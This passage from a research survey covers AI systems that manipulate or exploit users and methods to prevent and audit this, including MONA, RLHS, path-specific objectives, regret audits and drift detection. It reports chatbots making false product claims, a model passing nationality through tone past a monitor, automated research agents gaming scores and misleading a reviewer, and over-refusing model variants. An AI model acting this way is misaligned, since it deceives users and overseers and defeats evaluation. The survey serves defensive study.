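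| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value by their starting preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommenders scored better in the last two columns partly because they were trained on those same measures.

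These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, while a real company would have only a model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the model instead, the penalized recommender did almost as well. The model overestimated the sum of the unpenalized recommender's three scores, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

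The method also has to assume a rule that connects people's choices to their preferences. If people click on impulse, the model will record the impulse as a preference. In Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison to a party guest eating potato chips, it would treat the guest's appetite for chips as a preference the recommender should not change.

### Rewards that ignore changes in the person

A penalty directly discourages change, but someone has to choose its weight. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead removes the reward for causing change. The paper focuses on what it calls delicate states, such as a person's political views, where a good outcome is hard to specify and a bad one is easy to cause.

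Ordinary training looks for the action $a$ with the highest expected reward $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, where $Z_a$ is how the delicate state develops after that action. The path-specific objective replaces this with

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. The system gets credit for what its action achieves directly, but the calculation treats the person as if they had developed the way they would have under the default.

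Suppose that the default in the two-round example leaves the person's tastes unchanged. If B starts at 0.4, it counts as 0.4 in both rounds, so showing it twice is worth 0.8 and A wins with 1.0, even without a penalty weight. If B starts at 0.6, showing it twice is worth 1.2 and B wins. The person's taste then shifts as a side effect, although the objective gave no credit for the shift.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10 points, while the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

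They also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their interests drifted even under random recommendations. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster by showing the same topics more often.

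The approach is therefore safe only if a system with no incentive to change people is unlikely to harm them by accident. A feed that shows people more of whatever they have just watched could fail this condition. The path-specific effects are also hard to estimate. No experiment can measure them directly beyond a single step, because the same person would have to see an item and also develop as if they had not seen it. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate them.

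### The problem of a neutral baseline

Both methods rely on an estimate of how the person would have developed without the system's influence. But people's preferences change all the time, and there may be no neutral version of a person to compare with. Someone who stops using one app may read a newspaper or open another app instead, and each would influence them differently.

Random recommendations are not neutral either. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations moved users' tastes in roughly the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. They also depend on the catalog, so if most videos in it are extreme, most random recommendations will be too. Comparing people's later preferences with their starting ones avoids this problem, but it counts any change in taste as harm, even learning to enjoy jazz.

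The choice of baseline can change the penalty a lot. In the two-round example, the person's chance of clicking B rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose it would have risen to 0.7 anyway because their friends were talking about B. The recommender then caused a shift of only 0.1, so its penalty is a quarter of what it would be if the baseline were the person's starting preferences, which would give a shift of 0.4.

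Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines are crude. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see all the available content and decide freely how their own tastes should develop, but nobody can collect such data. They combine several imperfect baselines instead and treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. They also point out that using ordinary engagement training is already a choice about how much change to accept, because it does not penalize changing users, however large the change.

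The path-specific objective depends less on finding the right baseline. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the system's own action removes the reward for changing people. A poorly chosen one may lead to worse recommendations, but it doesn't restore the incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compared three baselines, and all of them slowed the drift by similar amounts.

Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. The first leaves room for people to change their minds because of good arguments or evidence.

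Every baseline does involve a judgment. This is a serious problem for penalties, because designers have to decide how much change is too much, but it is a weaker objection to removing the incentive. The objection also doesn't apply to systems that exploit people without changing what they want. A person whose booking failed wanted the ticket both before and after the chatbot lied about the booking. But neither penalties nor removing the incentive would prevent that lie, since the chatbot doesn't need to change anyone's preferences.

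### Approval in place of outcomes

Some manipulation takes several steps without changing what people want. In the trust game by Dezfouli and colleagues, the selfish adversary, playing the trustee, repaid people generously until they invested more, then kept the money. A short-sighted trustee would have no reason to build trust in order to betray it, but it would also have no reason to repay anything, because each repayment costs it money now.

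Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the useful kind of foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it with the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

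Here $\gamma$, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. In the two-round example where B starts at 0.6, if the overseer foresaw the shift and lowered B's score by more than 0.1, the system would choose A instead.

In one test, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. Another model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.

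With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully, without mentioning nationality. With MONA, the reward for the final decision no longer reinforced the rewriting. Changing the nationality on an application then did not affect how well the model's decisions scored.

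The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on results. They passed each rewritten application to a frozen model and approved the rewrite if that model's decision scored well. Because the frozen model did not change, the learner soon found a tone that steered it. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems good without seeing its result.

MONA does not address manipulation that works in a single step, such as sycophancy, an example given by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. A system trained with MONA can also gain by misleading the overseer about where a step will lead. And MONA gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players. For these reasons, the researchers advised in January 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time. They developed it for systems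 whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and AI agents have become far more capable since they gave that advice.

### Ratings given after the consequences

False promises can earn good ratings because people usually rate an answer before they find out what comes of it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows raters simulated consequences before they rate, because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

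The main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. A large language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. The customer rates the chatbot only after the simulation reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs. The product's real features don't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising the customer's hopes no longer raises the rating.

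The researchers measured the benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When the simulated customers rated the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to them fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although none of the three did. A chatbot trained on the later ratings told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

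Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in each way on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. A company that collected only immediate ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. In the study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, real users of Claude similarly gave fewer thumbs-up ratings once they had acted on unsuitable advice.

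Shopping is an easy case because it is easy to check whether a television has the right resolution. The consequences of advice about a marriage can take years to appear, and nobody can simulate them reliably. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events would need a more flexible simulation. The training also barely affected sycophancy on a separate benchmark, where the score fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. Another problem is that a later rating comes from someone the system may have changed. For example, a person who has acquired a taste for B may be glad that the recommender kept showing it.

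MONA and RLHS give opposite advice about whether a rater should see the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that showing outcomes is risky for very capable systems, because it rewards plans that produce good-looking results by means nobody understands. Their loan experiment supports this, but the outcome there was biased, since using nationality improved the score. When a conversation is short and people can easily check the result, as in the shopping test, seeing the outcome probably prevents more deception than it encourages. The case for hiding the outcome is stronger when the system has many steps in which to influence it.

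### Training flattery out of a model

Sycophancy can occur in a single reply and often has no outcome anyone can check, so most of these proposals do little to reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports progress with a different approach. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

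The sycophancy experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters. The best method closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect ones. It creates a temporary "teacher" by shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trains the original model to match the teacher's answers. This training uses no user ratings, so nothing in it rewards pleasing the user.

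The training method mattered much more than the training data. Agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even when they could create their own examples. Letting the model learn from a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. The best method closed about two-thirds of the gap on giving honest feedback and a third on judging whether users were in the wrong. The way the scores were combined implies that it closed less than 10% on the remaining test, which covers whether a model goes along with a user's wrong answer.

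For all ten failures, the best methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones, although the humans could not refine their ideas. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the released model.

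A model can also look less harmful by refusing more often. When the agents worked on ten problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed all the checks closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion and 14.2% of the gap on emotional reliance. Another version closed 64.5% and 30.2% of these gaps, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

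Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning. If a company later trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, the incentive to flatter would return, and the results of Williams and colleagues suggest that adding safety examples would do little to offset it. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that training a model to answer consistently, a common remedy for sycophancy, can entrench the model's existing bad tendencies.

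The agents sometimes tried to exploit the people and programs evaluating them. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, while eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes involved cheating.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure. These include sycophancy, but not gradual changes in what a system's users want.

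## How exploitation can be detected

Only a system's developers can change its training. Regulators, researchers and customers have to detect exploitation from outside, and the tests they can run depend on their access. Some have a copy of the target or can control what the system sees. Others can experiment on a platform's users, and many have only a record of what people did.

### Training an exploiter against a copy of the target

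An investigator with a copy of the target can train a best response to it, as an attacker would, and measure the winnings. Dewey and colleagues tested Solly, their Liar's Poker program, this way. They froze Solly at various points in its training and trained a separate exploiter for each seat at the table, each for a million steps. In the three-player game, the exploiter faced two copies of Solly. Exploiters won 0.25 units a round from later versions, compared with the 2 units a round that a player would earn by winning every round with a successful bid. Three copies of Solly playing each other would average zero across the seats, because every unit one player wins comes from the others, so the exploiters' gain came from adapting to Solly.

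The test also revealed a weakness that a short match against experts could not. In the two-player game, Solly lost $4 per 100 hands to elite human players, but the standard error was $10, so it may have been just as good as they were. It lost $12 per 100 hands to the exploiter, with a standard error of only $3 because the exploiter could play 1,000 hands without getting tired.

These winnings are only a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, which depends on the best of all possible opponents:

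$$\max_{\pi}\, u(\pi, \pi_T) \;\ge\; u(\hat\pi, \pi_T)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the target's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the exploiter that training found, and $u$ is the exploiter's average winnings. Training may have missed a better exploiter because the network was too small, the practice was too short, or the winning plan starts with moves that look bad. Dewey and colleagues checked the first possibility by making the exploiter's layers four times as large, which did not raise its score. The other two are harder to rule out. For example, the patched version of KataGo beat its original adversary every time but often lost to a retrained adversary.

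If an exploiter wins reliably, the target has a real weakness, even if nobody has used it yet. A failure shows only that the target withstood one method after a limited amount of practice by the exploiter, so the report should state that amount.

Nobody can copy a person, so the same test on people has to use a model of them. An exploiter trained on a model may be taking advantage of errors in the model, and only a trial with real people can show whether it is. Dezfouli and colleagues ran such trials, but with only a few cents at stake. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a trial in which the exploiter tried to prolong someone's gambling.

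### Changing one habit at a time

If investigators can control what the system sees, they can test whether its behavior depends on a particular user habit. They give it two simulated users who differ only in that habit and compare what it does. For example, a shopping assistant might serve one customer who always accepts the first suggestion and another who compares prices. If it recommends more expensive products only to the first, its behavior depends on the habit. If it treats both the same, it isn't using that habit, though it may be using another.

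When the system is frozen, this comparison shows what it has already learned. An investigator who can also retrain the system on each kind of customer can find out what it would learn, which matters if the developer keeps updating the product.

*COGENT* (2026) describes software for such comparisons. It simulates a computer user and lets researchers edit the user's memory, traits and ways of processing information separately. In one demonstration, changing how careful the user is changes whether it checks its work before submitting it. The software records a run under each condition and the steps that connect the edit to the outcome. The demonstrations cover individual scenarios and examine the user's behavior, so researchers would still have to connect the simulated user to a system suspected of exploiting people.

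Two earlier experiments come close to a full test for exploitation. When Williams and colleagues added two lines describing a user as dependent on the chatbot, it switched from warning against methamphetamine to recommending it. When Dezfouli and colleagues kept the same adversaries but changed their targets, most of the steering disappeared.

A field experiment shows a deployed recommender adapting to a change in its users' behavior. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The researchers think the campaign revealed a high demand for the videos it promoted, which ordinary use would not have shown, and the recommender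 adapted to meet it. This is weaker evidence than a simulation that changes only one habit, because the campaign changed what people saw as well as how they behaved. But a trial that held the recommender fixed would have missed much of the effect, so investigators should let the system keep learning during a test.

Tests with simulated users can also miss exploitation when those users are too direct. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person setting up a voice assistant who asked for a female voice, accepted a Colombian one, and asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech only after having trouble with it. The simulated user asked for the later choice immediately. People who discover what they want as they go give a system more chances to steer them, so a system may exploit them even if it treats direct simulated users well.

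### Testing susceptible users separately

An overall failure rate can hide serious harm to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users whom one chatbot learned to target. Testing that group separately avoids this problem. If a chatbot fails half of the people in the group, the chance of finding no failures in a test of 20 of them is about one in a million.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) applies this approach to mental health. Its method, SIM-VAIL, uses simulated users with different vulnerabilities, each paired with a particular risk. One plays a depressed person who has been skipping therapy and repeatedly asks whether it is okay to take a break from treatment, to see whether the chatbot supports the avoidance. Another invites the chatbot to confirm that the user is worthless. The audit also includes control users and repeats the test with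 rewritten instructions.

The control users matter because a chatbot can give bad advice to everyone. Bad advice to the depressed user shows a safety problem, but it shows targeting only if a control user who makes the same request gets better advice. Different replies can also be appropriate, since a good therapist speaks differently to someone in a crisis. Investigators therefore need to decide beforehand which replies count as harmful. DarkBench, which averages each model's results over one set of prompts, was not built to find such differences between users.

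A test that finds no gap between groups can still miss harm to groups it left out and rare harm to groups it included. If a chatbot gives no harmful replies in 300 conversations with a group, its true rate for that group could still be as high as about 1%. Testing more groups helps, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

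The hardest part is choosing the groups. Clinicians know to check users with depression, but a chatbot can learn to use any cue that predicts good ratings, and in one simulation by Williams and colleagues the cue was a user's favorite color. Testing a wide range of users would help find groups that nobody had thought to define, and the 18,576 psychological profiles that Li and colleagues built from their psychotherapy cases are enough for such a search. An investigator could find a suspicious group in half of the profiles and then check it in the other half to guard against false alarms.

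### Measuring how far a platform can move people

Simulations can't show how much influence a platform has over its real users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. A platform's performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

where $U$ is a group of people and $F$ is the set of things the platform could do. What person $u$ does now is $z(u)$, and $z_f(u)$ is what they would do if the platform took action $f$. The distance measures how different the two are, and "sup" picks out the action with the largest effect. For example, if some change to a video feed would add 30 minutes of viewing a day for half of its users and 10 for the rest, the platform's power over viewing time is at least 20 minutes.

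Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can do nearly as well by learning from people's existing behavior as by steering it. In their simplified market, a company has the most performative power when it can personalize its decisions, and two companies competing for the same customers can end up with no such power.

An investigator can measure a company's power by changing something and observing the response, without knowing what the company is trying to maximize or how its algorithm works. The effect of any single change is a lower bound on the company's total power.

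Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (*An engine not a camera*, 2024) did this for online search without the search companies' help. Their browser extension, Powermeter, rearranged some results before the page appeared, using a randomly chosen arrangement for each search. This added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

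Google's top result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it got 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. For searches with shopping boxes, adding ads and boxes and moving the result down one place together cut its clicks by 66%. The researchers chose these changes because the European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in a similar way.

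Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so position clearly matters a lot. But Google's first choice got more clicks in the top spot than its second or third choice did when placed there. People evidently trust the top result partly because it is often the best one. The researchers had personally contacted the volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. However, the Commission had found a similar loss of clicks for a two-place drop in Britain.

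High performative power shows that a platform could do harm. Hardt and colleagues recommend treating it as a reason to investigate, because linking power to harm requires a separate argument. Low power is reassuring only about the behavior that the investigator measured. For example, a shop might raise its prices for customers who never compare them. Those customers keep buying exactly what they bought before, so the increase is profitable and the shop's power over their purchases is zero.

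The audits of Twitter and X compared what a ranking showed people with what they valued, but didn't change anyone's feed to measure the response. Platforms can run experiments that change feeds far more easily than outsiders can. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), independent researchers can use only the features that a platform makes public, see less of what happens and may come into conflict with the platform's policies. Browser extensions avoid some of these limits, but the Powermeter extension could only reorder or hide what Google had already sent, and a similar tool could not retrain the system that ranks a feed.

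### Audits based on regret

Economists have developed a different kind of audit for pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other. Under American law, high prices generally count as illegal collusion only if sellers agreed to them, and two algorithms may never make an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) therefore proposes checking each seller's results. A competitive seller charges whatever price earns it the most under current conditions. If a seller could have earned much more by changing its prices, it may have been keeping them high as part of collusion.

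The audit measures this with calibrated regret, another name for swap regret:

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ (\sigma(p_t) - c)\, x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t - c)\, x_t(p_t) \Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $c$ is the seller's cost per item and $x_t(p)$ is how much it would have sold at price $p$. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, such as "charge $8 whenever you charged $10". Suppose that a seller always charges $10 and sells 40 items a round, but would have sold 80 at $8:

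| Cost per item | Profit at $10 | Profit at $8 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $240 | $320 | $80 |
| $6 | $160 | $160 | $0 |
| $7 | $120 | $80 | $0 |

An auditor has to know the range of reasonable costs, because a seller that would fail the audit at its true cost of $4 can pass if it can plausibly claim a cost of $6. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found that some sellers using Q-learning reached high prices and failed an audit with a narrow range of costs, but passed when the range extended far above their true cost.

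The auditor also has to know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the original version, the seller has to try every price occasionally and log its sales and the probability of charging each price. The refined version lets the seller avoid some prices, but assumes the worst about what it would have earned at them.

This audit does not detect a system that exploits its customers. Low regret means that the seller is close to a best response, and exploitation is a best response to someone's habits. Hartline and colleagues state that optimizing is not collusion. Their demand function $x_t$ takes customers' behavior as given, including any tendency to overlook a renewal fee. A shop that is better at exploiting that tendency has lower regret, so it passes the audit more easily.

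Applying the test to the target's records is more promising. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a proof that if the target's swap regret is $r$, its opponent can average at most

$$S + C\,r$$

where $S$ is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn by committing to a policy in advance, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the game. A company could run this check on the software that bids for its advertising. High regret would mean that the software could have done better with a simple change of rule, either because someone is manipulating it or because it bids badly. Low regret limits how much anyone can gain by manipulating it, but Hartline gives a game in which $C$ can be as large as one likes, so even a small regret may leave room for a large gain.

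The auditor may not need to know what an ad is worth to the bidder. Hartline describes a method for finding which combinations of value and regret fit a record of bids. It requires knowing what other bids would have won and cost, which an auction house can calculate. Nobody can make the same calculation for a person scrolling through a feed, because the log doesn't show how much better off they would have been spending the evening differently.

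Even with complete records, measuring regret can fail to detect steering. People steered by RaCaS, the winning program in the choice engineering competition, collected about as many rewards as they would have by always choosing the same option, so on average they had no regret. They had no swap regret on average either, because replacing every choice of one option with the other means always choosing the same option, which earns that same total. Yet people facing other programs collected more rewards. Regret compares a person's rewards with what simple alternative choices would have earned from the same sequence of rewards, so it doesn't account for how RaCaS changed the sequence in response to their choices.

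Audits that examine one party at a time also miss correlations between parties. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider bidders whose bids each look competitive but tend to be high or low together. If two bids are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3. If they are always identical, it averages 1/2, so the seller gets less even though each bidder's own distribution of bids is the same. In an experiment with 20 language models, bids from copies of the same model were slightly correlated (0.053 after accounting for the information they shared), while bids from different models showed almost no correlation.

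Comparing bidders with each other can in principle detect collusion. But in 24 days of auction data from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ordinary pairs of bidders were so similar that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a correlation threshold of at least 0.50. One company may also lawfully bid under several identities, which produces the same pattern as collusion. More data does not fix this, because the bidders really do behave alike.

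Regulators can learn more about a pricing algorithm if they can query it directly. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that an auditor can query frozen algorithms without seeing their code. The auditor maps how the algorithms respond to each situation and looks for patterns associated with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. Two features of these maps were strongly correlated with a standard profit-based measure of collusion. An auditor could query a subscription company's retention system in the same way, to see whether every route a departing customer takes leads back to another offer. This map would show obstruction more directly than the company's profits could.

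### Looking for drift in behavior logs

An investigator may have only a record of what people did and what they got for it. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose fitting a small model to each person's record to check whether the person has started responding to events unusually. They call this the first deployable method for auditing manipulation through rewards.

They analyzed human choices in two laboratory tasks like those Dezfouli and colleagues used: choosing between two options, and responding to one signal but not another. Their model is a recurrent neural network whose memory holds only four numbers, few enough that researchers can see how it works. If the same event keeps happening, such as choosing the first option and getting nothing, the network's preference eventually settles at a fixed point, and the audit tracks where that point is.

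In the two-option task, the fixed point after an unrewarded choice of the first option was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 with an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds, as their units suggest, the probability of choosing one of the options rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues found that the fixed points moved significantly only after unrewarded choices, which is consistent with the adversary working mainly by changing how people reacted to disappointment. In the other task, the fixed point for the signal to hold back moved from −2.81 to +1.32.

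A person's fixed point under ordinary conditions also predicted how strongly the adversary would affect them. The correlation was −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation between people. Separately, 36% of participants resisted the adversary, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options to begin with.

These effects are substantial, but turning them into a deployable audit would be hard. The laboratory tasks have two possible actions and a clear reward after each one. A video feed has millions of items, and its log doesn't record which ones disappointed the user. The audit also needs a reference group whose rewards nobody has manipulated. Researchers can create one in the laboratory by giving rewards at random, but most users of a feed have never seen it without its ranking.

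Drift also has many innocent causes, such as a new job or a real improvement in one option. A useful control would be a group for whom the favored option really gives higher rewards. If their fixed points moved as far as those of manipulated people, the method would be detecting learning rather than manipulation.

False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If a platform manipulated 1% of its users, and the test flagged 90% of them and 5% of everyone else, only about 15% of the people flagged would be victims. Comparing whole groups would be more reliable than diagnosing individuals, especially since people playing rock-paper-scissors changed their rules for choosing moves every few rounds without anyone steering them.

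George and colleagues suggest that their method could warn of manipulation before its effects on behavior are visible. This can be true only in a limited sense, because all of the model's information about a person comes from their behavior. The method might detect a change in how someone responds to losses before their overall choices shift, which would still be useful. However, it could also help an exploiter choose targets by identifying the most susceptible people.

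For now, an alarm from this method is a reason to look at what the system was doing at the time. The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that there was no exploitation, because a system can exploit a stable habit, such as a customer always forgetting to cancel, for years without causing any drift in behavior.

### Telling exploitation from good service

A good music recommender would show several of these signs of exploitation. It adapts to people's habits, treats different listeners differently, strongly affects what they play and may change their taste. A habit-change test would also be positive for a clinic's booking system, whether it used records of missed appointments to help patients or to charge them more.

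To tell exploitation from good service, an investigator has to measure how adapting to a person's habit affects both the system's earnings and the person. Turning the adaptation off for randomly chosen people gives an estimate of both effects, if someone measures how people fare by their own standards. Companies already measure their own gains in A/B tests. To measure how people fare, a company could ask users a month later whether they would make the same choice again, or check an outcome they clearly care about, such as whether a product did what the buyer needed. Neither measure is perfect, because the system may have changed the standard people judge it by, and an average can hide a small group that loses a lot.

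The tests also differ in who can realistically run them:

| Test | Access needed | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Train an exploiter | A frozen copy of the target and a great deal of practice against it | Anyone, if the target is free to download |
| Change one habit | The system, with control over users' messages and histories | Developers, or outsiders with test accounts |
| Test subgroups | The same, plus a way to define or recognize each group | Developers, or outsiders with test accounts |
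| Measure performative power | Random changes to what real people see | Platforms, or outsiders with a browser extension |
| Measure regret | Every choice and result, with estimates for the alternatives and a range of costs or values | Regulators that can require logs, or a company checking its own software |
| Look for drift | Each person's choices and rewards, including some from before any manipulation | Platforms, or researchers to whom users donate their data |

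Test accounts are the easiest way to check a system for exploitation, but a company can recognize them and treat them differently. Hartline and colleagues prefer to audit data from actual use, citing Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests because they ran differently during them. Most of this data belongs to the companies under investigation, and it rarely includes what users wanted.
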